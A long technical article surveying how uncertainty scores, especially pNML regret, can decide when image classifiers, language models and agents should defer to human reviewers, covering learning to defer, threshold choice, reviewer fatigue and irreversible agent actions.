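- the average confidence and the disagreement of a five-network ensemble
- Monte Carlo dropout and last-layer Laplace
- SWAG, and ACNML with the same Gaussian
- last-layer pNML and IF-COMP, using both the regret and the confidence of the pNML prediction
- a weighted sum of softmax error probability and regret

All methods should use the same American validation images for tuning, since a clinic may not know what shift to expect. An ensemble changes the predicted labels as well as the ranking, so the experiment needs two comparisons. The first would use every score to rank the errors of the same network. The second would use each method's own predictions and count the errors left at 90%, 70% and 50% coverage, separately for the American and Indian photographs.

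The number of images limits how small a difference the experiment could detect. If a method keeps half of the 2,929 Indian photographs and gets 8% of those wrong, it leaves about 117 errors, a count that could vary by chance by about 10 in either direction. The experiment should therefore compare the methods image by image and be repeated with several separately trained networks.

ACNML and SWAG use the same Gaussian, so if ACNML left fewer errors, the likely reason would be pNML's worst-case principle. If the regret helped only as part of the weighted sum, it would be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs alongside softmax confidence, but not as a replacement for it. The experiment should also group images with nearly equal softmax confidence and check whether, within each group, those with higher regret are wrong more often. If they are not, the extra gradients add nothing to softmax confidence,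 which the network already computes.

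## When should a high score go to a human, and where should the threshold sit?

Deferring the 3,000 CIFAR-10 images with the highest Deep pNML regret left 70 of the network's 816 errors among the other 7,000. If a person labels all 3,000 deferred images correctly, the total stays at 70. If the person mislabels 5% of them, the total is 220, and at 25% it is 820, slightly more than the network makes alone. Deferring a case therefore helps only if the person is more reliable than the model on that kind of case and has time to look at it.

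### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the loss from a review as a constant. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replace the constant with the reviewer's actual loss on each case, and call this learning to defer. They prove that the older approach is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is always the same, as it is for a reviewer who never errs. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse, the model should decide those cases despite its uncertainty.

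If an error does equal harm whoever makes it, the best rule is to defer when

P(model wrong | x) − P(human wrong | x) > c,

where c is the same relative loss from a review as in Chow's rule, 0.1 in the X-ray example. If the model is wrong on 25% of scans with an implant and the radiologist on 5%, the difference is 0.2 and the scans should go to the radiologist. If both are wrong on half of the ambiguous shadows, the difference is zero. The model should keep those scans, although it is least certain about them, unless the radiologist can order another test.

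Under this rule, the pNML regret looks more useful than it did as an error detector, because the errors it misses on ambiguous shadows are ones a radiologist could not have prevented either. No published study appears to have tested whether regret predicts the gap between model and human performance better than softmax confidence does.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains the classifier and the deferral rule together by adding a "defer" output to the network. The training loss falls when the network gives more weight to the correct label and, on cases the human got right, to "defer". If r is the chance that the human is right, the ideal network gives each label its true probability divided by 1 + r, and gives "defer" r/(1 + r). For a scan with a 60% chance of disease and a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.32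 for disease, 0.21 for no finding and 0.47 for "defer". The "defer" output is the largest, so the scan goes to the radiologist.

A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, estimate the human's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. For example, a classifier that can only draw a straight line may face two groups of patients, the first of which the radiologist always reads correctly. A line fitted to all the patients may suit neither group, but a line fitted only to the second can work well. In simulations of this kind, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average.

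The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10 photographs with a simulated average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and separate training 95.1%. But the jointly trained system sent 48% of the images to the annotator, compared with about 21% for the separately trained system, so some of the gain may have come from using the annotator more often.

### When the learned policy is out of date

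Learning to defer uses past cases to estimate how often the model and the human are right. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system in a changing environment should therefore switch between deferral policies according to its epistemic uncertainty.

Pearson (2024) tested a classifier on applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent, after adding noise to 20% of the test cases. On the most heavily altered ones, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.50, no better than chance, while its expected calibration error rose from 5.6% to 36.2%. A policy that relies on such a classifier's confidence to decide when to defer will keep cases it should hand to a human.

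The switching method estimates how common applications like the new one were among past frauds and among past legitimate applications. If both estimates are below a cutoff, it sends the application to the available expert with the best average record. Otherwise, it uses the ordinary learning-to-defer method. The table shows the average loss per 100 applications when experts handle 40% of them.

| Noise | Switching | Learning to defer | Novelty rejection | Random deferral |
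|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.06 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Low, all features | 5.18 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium, all features | 5.25 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High, all features | 4.83 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Under the heaviest noise, switching reduced the loss by 18% compared with learning to defer, but it made no difference when only the numerical features were noisy. In a larger set of tests, learning to defer beat novelty rejection 94% of the time when the noise was mild and experts handled at least 40% of cases, while novelty rejection won 78% of the time under medium or high noise. These results support choosing between the two policies based on the conditions.

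However, Pearson simulated the experts and made them more accurate than the classifier on average, so sending them the unfamiliar cases was likely to help. Real experts may also struggle with unfamiliar cases. Some forms of learning to defer may handle these cases better than the one Pearson tested. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reports robust performance across several datasets and types of corruption. The pNML regret could replace Pearson's density estimate as the signal for switching, but nobody appears to have tried it.

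### Three ways to set a threshold

Regret is measured in nats or bits, and theory doesn't determine the value above which a case should go to a human. A threshold also doesn't carry over from one network to another, so a hospital has to set one using its own data.

It can start from a review budget. If radiologists can read 500 of the 10,000 scans that arrive each day, the threshold goes at the 95th percentile of regret on recent scans. This requires no labels. A good ranking also reduces the number of reviews a given accuracy target requires. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the share of outputs that people must review:

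share = (target accuracy − model accuracy) / ((1 − model accuracy) × catch rate),

where the catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers correct when they see them. The formula fits cases chosen at random. For a model with the Deep pNML network's accuracy of 91.8%, a target of 97% and a catch rate of 80%, people would have to review 79% of the images. Reviewing the 30% with the highest regret would raise accuracy to 97.8%, if reviewers never change a correct label to a wrong one.

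Muric and Minton find the best pair of thresholds for each budget when scans with a probability of disease between the two go to a human. They again assume calibrated probabilities and a perfect reviewer. In one of their simulated distributions, most probabilities are near 0 or 1, and the model alone would make about 118 errors per 1,000 scans. Only 26 of those scans have probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and reviewing them prevents about 9 errors. Widening the band to between 0.1 and 0.9 prevents about 90 errors but requires 515 reviews, and each additional review prevents about half as many errors, on average, as each of the first 26.

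A threshold based on losses requires labelled cases with answers from both the model and the human. The hospital groups these cases by regret and counts the errors in each group. In the invented example below, an error has a loss of 10 and a review has a loss of 1.

| Regret (nats) | Model wrong | Radiologist wrong | Average saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 4% | 3% | −0.9 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 12% | 6% | −0.4 |
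| 0.05 to 0.2 | 25% | 8% | 0.7 |
| Above 0.2 | 40% | 12% | 1.8 |

The threshold should be 0.05 nats, because reviews save more than they cost above that level but not below it. With 200 cases in each group, the estimate of a 25% error rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the threshold may be wrong if the groups are small.

Conformal risk control uses labelled held-out cases to choose a threshold that keeps errors within a set limit. Suppose the hospital wants the model to keep and mislabel at most 2% of arriving scans. With 999 held-out scans, it lowers the threshold until the model keeps and mislabels at most 19 of them. The model might also keep and mislabel the new scan, which would make at most 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If the new scan comes from the same population as the others, any of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the model keeps and mislabels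 it is at most 2%.

This guarantee is an average over all arriving scans, so if the model keeps half of them, up to 4% of its own decisions can be wrong. The errors can also fall mostly on one group. If a tenth of the scans come from children, and the model keeps and mislabels 15% of those, they account for 1.5 of the 2 percentage points of allowed error. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many scans humans must review, since a model that defers every scan meets it.

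The limit no longer holds if the population changes. When Pearson used a related conformal method to produce sets of possible labels, the sets contained the true label about as often as intended on the training data but less often on the noisy test data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrations, explains that no guarantee can cover every shift unless it rests on assumptions about the shift or the model can abstain. However, a model that abstains may have to defer every input if all of them are unfamiliar.

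| Threshold set by | What it guarantees without shift | What can happen after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, with a fixed threshold | About the planned share of deferrals | The number of deferrals rises or falls |
| Budget, with the highest scores sent each day | The exact number of deferrals | More errors among the cases the model keeps |
| Cost | The lowest average loss a threshold on this score can give, if the estimates are accurate | The same score means a different chance of error |
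| Conformal risk control | A limit on the average share of cases kept and wrong | Errors exceed the limit |

A hospital can combine these methods, for example by choosing the threshold with conformal risk control and then checking whether it has enough radiologists. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* applies the conformal approach to the choice between model and human, so the output can contain both when the evidence doesn't show which should decide.

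### False alarms and overload

Suppose 1% of 10,000 daily scans are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of the familiar ones. It flags 95 unfamiliar scans and 495 familiar ones, so only 16% of its alarms are for unfamiliar scans. Many detectors do worse. Last-layer regret on ResNet-34 caught 26% of the iSUN images at the same false-alarm rate. If it caught 26% of the unfamiliar scans here, 5% of its alarms would be for unfamiliar scans.

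A higher threshold might catch 80% of the unfamiliar scans and flag only 1% of the familiar ones. The radiologists would then receive 179 scans, of which 45% would be unfamiliar, but the model would decide 20 unfamiliar scans on its own instead of 5. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm misreading those 15 additional scans could do. Some of the flagged familiar scans are also worth reviewing, because the model may have misread them.

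Now suppose the threshold defers 5% of the 10,000 scans, or 500, which is all the team can read. The hospital then installs new scanners, and the share deferred rises to 40%. With the first detector's rates, this would happen if about 39% of scans became unfamiliar. About 92% of the 4,000 alarms would now be real, but the team could read only one in eight.

If the other 3,500 scans wait each day, the backlog after five days is 17,500 scans, or 35 days of reading. If they go back to the model, it decides cases that its trigger marked as unsafe. Sending only the 500 highest scores keeps the workload constant but also leaves the model to decide the other flagged scans. The hospital therefore needs a plan for days when deferrals exceed capacity, such as bringing in more staff, postponing routine scans or returning to the old scanners.

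The number of deferrals can give an early warning that the population has changed. If scans are independent and the population has not changed, 10,000 scans produce about 500 deferrals, with a standard deviation of 22, so a count of 600 on one day would be very unlikely by chance. Pearson's system gives unfamiliar applications more priority when they appear more often than expected from the training data.

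### Reviewers who tire or trust too much

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They therefore raised about 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients in the late morning.

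Mou and colleagues train a deferral policy that uses the time and the reviewer's recent record to send fewer cases when the reviewer's accuracy is likely to be low. They tested it by replaying the real answers of three people who had labelled CIFAR-10 images. The policy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than one that ignores time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. With chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired during the day, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84. A hospital would probably see a smaller gain, because Mou and colleagues exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare.

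Most of the benefit came from accounting for the usual pattern of fatigue rather than monitoring the individual. In simulations with the CIFAR-10 annotators, removing all feedback on recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit by raising the threshold at times of day when its radiologists usually make more mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models fatigue as a result of accumulated workload. If that is right, a low threshold has a second drawback, because every unnecessary review makes later ones less reliable.

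Reviewers may also misuse the model's answer when they see it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) cites experiments in which people struggled to judge from a model's confidence when to trust it. It also cites a proof that calibration alone doesn't solve the problem. The table below shows why, using invented figures for the true chance of disease in four equally large groups of patients.

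| | Model reports 40% | Model reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks disease unlikely | 10% | 70% |
| Doctor suspects disease | 70% | 50% |

The model is calibrated, since the columns average 40% and 60%. But when the doctor suspects disease, the higher report goes with a lower chance of disease. If treatment is worthwhile above 60%, the doctor should treat these patients when the model reports 40% and not when it reports 60%. A doctor who sensibly treats more readily when the model reports a higher chance of disease would never do this. Corvelo Benz and colleagues cite evidence that people decide better when the chance of disease rises with both the doctor's confidence and the model's. One precaution is to hide the model's answer until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

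Some reviewers have the opposite problem and check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many went through every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. A trigger could reduce the number of answers to check, but only if reviewers trust it enough to skip the answers it doesn't flag.

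Corrections can also hide a decline in the model's accuracy. If reviewers see every output and correct 70% of the errors, then when the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the final accuracy falls only from 94% to 88%. Azevedo calls this masking and recommends judging the model by its uncorrected answers. With a trigger, reviewers see only the high-scoring cases, so the hospital also has to check some of the others. If radiologists spend 50 of their 500 daily reviews on randomly chosen scans that the model kept, they will have checked 1,500 after 30 days, and if 2% of those are wrong, they should find about 30 errors.

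### When a mistake cannot be undone

Setting a threshold by comparing the harm from an error with the harm from a review works poorly for rare disasters. If an error would do a million times as much harm as a review, the model should defer whenever its chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than one in a million. A hospital would need about 3 million cases that the model handled without deferring, and with no errors, to be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below one in a million. An agent also cannot safely learn to avoid disasters by trial and error.

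Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that can hand control to a mentor. The agent considers many possible models of the world and chooses the action with the best result under the worst plausible model. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about the models it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Over time, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. pNML also guards against the worst case, but over the possible labels for one input rather than over models of the world.

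*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each decision a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplies these probabilities. Even if every decision is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them is only 37%. The paper proves that in general an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what the agent learns about one input also applies to similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. The agent can rely on what it has learned only for inputs similar to those it has seen, so unfamiliarity is a natural reason to ask.

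These proofs assume a mentor who is always available and whose choices are safe to copy. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built YRC-Bench, a benchmark that tests help-seeking in practice, with simulated experts and a penalty for consulting them. The agent never interacts with an expert during training, then has to decide in changed environments when to act and when to hand over control. Standard learning to defer doesn't fit this setting because there are no past expert answers to learn from. A pNML score doesn't need them, but someone still has to choose its threshold before seeing the new environment. Danesh and colleagues propose a validation method for making such choices during development.

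## Can it work for language models and agents?

The X-ray model has two labels, so pNML needs two refits per scan. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of about 128,000, a typical size according to *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025). A 20-token answer is therefore one of about 10^102 possible texts, and pNML would need a refit for each.

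Computing description-length uncertainty for even a single token would take a long time. IF-COMP, which estimates each refit from a gradient, took about 0.002 seconds per label on a small image network. At that rate, comparing all possible next tokens would take about four minutes.

The sum also treats different wordings of one answer as different labels. Suppose refitting could give any of ten phrasings of "the capital is Canberra" a probability of 0.5. Together they would add 5 to K, so the regret would be at least 2.3 bits even though all ten mean the same thing. A workable version for text has to cover far fewer answers and preferably group them by meaning.

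### Multiple-choice questions

With four answer options, K has only four terms, so the regret is at most 2 bits. The closest published test on language models is by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* They refit a model with each possible label and call the rise in that label's probability its formability, Φ. Because the original probabilities add up to 1, the pNML regret is log(1 + ΣΦ). Their own score is ΣwΦ, where w is each label's original probability.

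For an exact Bayesian learner, wΦ is the variance of the label's probability across all plausible models. Learning that the label is y scales each model's weight in proportion to the probability p it assigned to y, so the average probability of y goes from E[p] to E[p²]/E[p]. Multiplying the difference by E[p] gives E[p²] − E[p]², which is the variance. If half the plausible models give an answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, refitting with that answer as the label raises the average from 0.5 to 0.82, and wΦ is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16.

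The regret gives much more weight to unlikely labels than the variance does. If refitting raises a label's probability from 0.01 to 0.31, the change adds 0.3 to K but only 0.003 to the variance. On images, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the variance was significantly better at finding errors on familiar data, while the regret was better at detecting unfamiliar data. They also compared both with the best of several other methods, including ensembles, dropout and Laplace, which partly provides the missing comparison on errors. Their results support using the regret to reject unfamiliar inputs rather than to find errors in general.

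Refitting a whole language model for every option would take too long, so Zargarbashi and colleagues froze the model and trained a LoRA adapter, which adds a pair of thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, an adapter of the size they used has 32,768 weights, compared with 4.2 million in the full matrix. They also replaced each refit with a single influence-function step.

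They tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on general-knowledge and medical exam questions, using 2,000 questions to train each adapter. Their variance score ranked errors better than many rival scores, but the entropy of the ordinary softmax probabilities, which needs no refitting, did better still. They suspect the single-step approximation was too crude. They also say the comparison was not entirely fair, because the rival scores came from a separately trained adapter. They compared the regret itself only on images.

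### Choosing whether to answer

Whether to answer at all is an even smaller choice. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures which option a model favours before it writes anything. The measure is the highest raw output among tokens that begin an ordinary answer, minus the highest among tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know". In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier trained on selected internal components of the models made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often.

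The margin involves no refitting, but pNML could use a similar choice for an agent, with "proceed" and "ask" as the labels, and would then need only two refits per decision. High regret would mean that past examples leave it unclear whether to ask in such a case, which is different from uncertainty about the answer itself. The developer would need past cases labelled with the right choice. If every similar case is labelled "proceed", the regret can be low on a request that the agent should have questioned. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

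### Sampling the model's own answers

Ng and colleagues' approximation can avoid the full sum. In their formula, K exceeds 1 by (1/n) E[g′G⁻¹g], where the expectation is over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. One could therefore sample ten answers to a question, compute the gradient for each, and average the ten values of g′G⁻¹g. This gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation, however many texts are possible.

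But a small sample can miss the answers that contribute most. In the earlier X-ray example, "no finding" had a probability of 0.1 but contributed 0.162 of the 0.18 by which K exceeded 1. Ten samples would miss it 35% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0.02 instead of 0.18. If the model were 99.9% confident, ten samples would miss the alternative 99% of the time. The estimate is least reliable for confident answers, which usually don't trigger deferral.

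The score also grows with the length of the answer. The gradient of a text's log probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and the cross terms between tokens average to zero over the model's own outputs, so the total is the sum of the tokens' separate scores. At 0.05 per token, a 20-token answer scores 1 and a 200-token answer scores 10, so the trigger would tend to defer long answers. Dividing by length would help, but the formula assumes small updates, and a total of 10 is far too large for that assumption to hold.

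No published study appears to have tried this estimate on free-form text. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) test a related estimate in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. They compute a single gradient, of the average token probability in the model's answer, and replace the curvature matrix with the identity matrix. Their score for epistemic uncertainty is the squared length of that gradient. For aleatoric uncertainty, they average p(1 − p) over the tokens.

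They compared these scores with P(True) and semantic entropy. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Semantic entropy is the entropy of sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. If six of ten answers give Canberra and four give Sydney, all worded differently, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits.

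The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether an answer is correct, averaged across four language models. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Average p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
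| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The gradient alone was little better than chance on TriviaQA. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can be equally confident in correct and incorrect facts. The method was 46 to 107 times faster than competing methods, but a classifier trained on the scores of three models did no better than chance on the fourth. So a threshold would need separate tuning for each model, as with image networks.

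These results are only indirect evidence about pNML, because the curvature matrix contains much of what pNML adds. Replacing that matrix with the identity in the last-layer formula would turn the leverage into the squared length of the embedding, which does not measure what the training data cover.

### Adapters and short lists of answers

Refitting only an adapter also reduces the amount of training data needed. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' tests, the curvature matrix was computed from the 2,000 questions used to train the adapter, not the text used to train the original model. But a topic missing from those questions can look unfamiliar even if the original training covered it thoroughly.

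Several Bayesian methods already use adapters. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports 1.23 times the training time of an ordinary adapter and almost the same peak memory. With two samples, estimating uncertainty takes about 1.5 times as much compute as an ordinary answer, and with four it takes about 2.8 times as much.

Such methods can still be badly calibrated under distribution shift. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes results for C-LoRA, one such method, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On questions like those it was trained on, its accuracy was 87% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.5%. Accuracy fell to 46% on chemistry questions and 40% on physics questions, while ECE rose to 26% and 30%.

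For open-ended questions, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses several adapters to find the lowest and highest probability of each answer on a finite list. The system commits to one answer if its lowest probability is above every other answer's highest, and otherwise returns a set of answers. pNML could use a similar list and refit the model once for each distinct meaning.

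Leaving answers off the list can only lower K, so the result would be a lower bound on the regret over all texts. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) proves a similar bound for entropy that uses only the most probable answers. The agent has reason to defer if the bound is high, but a low bound doesn't rule out high regret, because the omitted answers might have raised it.

### Who has the weights and training data?

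Users of closed models don't have the weights or embeddings that pNML needs, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that even the predicted probabilities are not always available. Open weights solve only part of the problem. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that the training data are typically unavailable even for openly released models.

Researchers can use other data as a substitute. For code, *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) uses part of The Stack v2, a public collection used to train many open code models. But a poor substitute can distort the score. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, then computed curvature from only one group of topics at a time. Each time, the uncertainty was too low on the topics that the substitute data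 covered. The identity matrix preserved the correct ranking better than any single-group substitute (a rank correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.920 to 0.962).

Researchers have run influence functions on large models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists studies that used them to trace language models' reasoning, factual recall and generalization back to training examples. Grünefeld and colleagues cite work on a model with 13 billion parameters in which an iterative method for inverting the curvature matrix ended up equivalent to using the identity matrix. They also cite evidence that in large language models the damping term, which researchers add to make the curvature matrix invertible, overwhelms the curvature. A calculation could therefore run at this scale and still lose the information about unfamiliar inputs that a pNML trigger needs.

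The company that trained a model is best placed to try this. It could compute the curvature once and return an uncertainty score with each answer, without revealing the weights or the data.

### Signals already in use

The simplest signals are the probability of the generated text and a confidence figure that the model outputs when prompted. A third signal is agreement, which is how similar several sampled answers are to each other. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested these signals, and a combination of text probability and agreement, on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

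| Task | Stated confidence | Text probability | Agreement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.65 | 0.67 | – | 0.69 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.55 | 0.84 | – | 0.79 |

Stated confidence was the weakest signal on every task. On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right. A system that deferred to humans when stated confidence fell below a threshold would almost never defer.

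Text probability works less well on long answers. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) examined 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on a set of expert science questions. Stated confidence and a method that multiplies token-level confidences were poorly calibrated, and only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated.

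They also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often pushes almost all the probability onto one answer letter. The model's confidence is then nearly the same for every question, so it can't be used to decide which questions to defer. Among models trained to reason at length, gpt-oss and Magistral had the same problem, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had probabilities that were more spread out.

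Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about this kind of training. They tested 80 models on a difficult multiple-choice exam and found that, in the Qwen3 family, training after the initial stage improved both calibration and ranking. The two studies may conflict because Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, while Müller and colleagues used only the probability of the answer letter.

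The best signal in Tao and colleagues' study was hedging language, such as "probably" or "might", which a second language model turned into a score. This signal needs only one answer and no access to the model's weights. But part of its success with small models came from the second model giving high uncertainty scores to responses that broke the instructions, many of which were wrong. The study left out agreement between repeated answers because it takes too much computation.

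*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Two agreement methods, Deg and EigV, did best overall, though the results depended on the task. Agreement can also do badly. Semantic entropy, another agreement method, had an AUROC of only 0.55 on TriviaQA in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests. Hobelsberger and colleagues got 0.79 for agreement on the same dataset, using a different model and a different measure of similarity.

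For now, agreement is a better starting point than pNML for most users of language models. It works through an ordinary online service, needs no training data, and evidence supports using it on long answers. Its main drawback is that the model must generate several answers instead of one. pNML might still provide useful information, because agreement depends on the answers a model already tends to give, while pNML also counts answers the model could easily have learned.

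### Errors over many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands, searching the web and editing files. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 core papers and classifies methods by the source of uncertainty, how they estimate it, and the stage of the agent's work. It argues that a confidence score for the final answer comes too late, because an early mistake affects everything after it.

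They also show that accurate confidence at each step does not give accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and reports 98% confidence every time. If errors are independent, it completes all 50 without an error 36% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs, it succeeds 98% of the time. Errors average one per run, so if no run contains more than one, every run contains exactly one and the agent never succeeds.

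Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were linked. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. A developer should therefore check a deferral trigger separately at early and late steps.

Token probabilities don't directly measure success either. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) notes that a model can give a high probability to fluent but incorrect text, and uses token probabilities as only one input to a larger estimate. Some of the uncertainty also lies outside the model. If a search tool returns an outdated page that looks normal, the token probabilities and the pNML regret may both be in their usual range.

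### An agent about to delete files

Suppose a user asks an agent to free space on a shared computer. The agent is about to permanently delete a folder of old results, and there is a 3% chance that someone still needs it. If deleting a needed folder counts as a loss of 500 units and asking the user counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from deleting is 15, so the agent should ask. If the agent can move the folder to a recycle bin instead, the loss from a mistake might be only 5 units. The expected loss is then 0.15, so the agent should move the folder without asking.

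For permanent deletion, asking is worth it whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.2%. A confidence score would have to be very accurate to be useful at that level. With few past cases, pNML at least errs on the side of caution. Suppose the agent treats such deletions like coin tosses, and all n so far have gone well. With ordinary maximum likelihood, the agent would never ask again after the first success. pNML puts the chance of a mistake at 1/(n + 2), so the agent would keep asking about permanent deletions until 499 had gone well, but would stop asking about the recycle bin after four.

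This calculation assumes that the deletions are alike. A neural network's regret depends on which folders have similar embeddings, so it can't be calculated from a simple count.

When the agent asks matters as much as the threshold. A question at step 20 is early enough to save the folder, but a warning in the final report comes too late. If the agent first misidentified the folder at step 3, asking then would also have saved 17 steps of work. Asking at every step, however, would interrupt the user 20 times, mostly about harmless actions such as listing files. A sensible rule is to calculate the score throughout and use a much lower threshold just before an action that cannot be undone.

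Lin and colleagues argue for estimating how much an intervention now would change the outcome, not just how likely the run is to fail. Handing a task to a human achieves little if it will fail whatever they do. But a brief check can be very valuable when the next command could destroy the only copy of some data, even if the run will probably succeed.

### Uncertainty about what the user wants

The agent might know exactly what is in the folder and still not know whether "free some space" includes deleting old results. The agent or an administrator can check whether anyone has opened the folder this year, but only the user can say what the request was meant to cover. A one-line question to the user would settle this, so the agent wouldn't need to hand over the whole task.

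pNML regret is a poor trigger for such questions. Suppose 1,000 earlier users made the same request, of whom 600 wanted only temporary files removed and 400 wanted old results removed as well. As with a coin after 1,000 tosses, the regret is only 0.0014 bits, but an agent that assumes the more common meaning is wrong 40% of the time. The entropy, 0.97 bits, does reveal the ambiguity. An agent could therefore use both scores: high regret would be a reason to check the facts or hand over, and high entropy with low regret a reason to ask what the user meant.

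A simulation by Zargarbashi and colleagues suggests that refitting can separate the two situations. They placed a test point between three clusters of data with different labels and moved the clusters closer together, so that the point gained neighbours but could still plausibly have any of the three labels. The average softmax entropy stayed between 82% and 92% of its maximum, while the sum of the formabilities fell from 0.94 to 0.20, equivalent to a drop in pNML regret from about 0.96 bits to 0.26. Nobody appears to have repeated this with ambiguous requests to a language model.

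Ou and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty in a model's parameters from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous or incomplete prompt. They note that small changes in wording can change a model's output even when its weights stay the same. An agent could use this distinction by drafting a plan for each plausible reading of a request. If the plans differ only in whether they delete old results, the agent should ask whether to delete them.

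Agents may need a separate trigger of this kind because language models do not reliably abstain when a request is unclear. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models often answered underspecified questions, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed this.

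## Which dangerous mistakes would leave the score low?

A low pNML regret means that, given the training data, the model could hardly learn a different answer. If the data are wrong, or if the model learned the wrong aim from them, the regret can be close to zero while the model does serious harm. The regret can also be low on an input chosen to fool the model.

### Wrong labels

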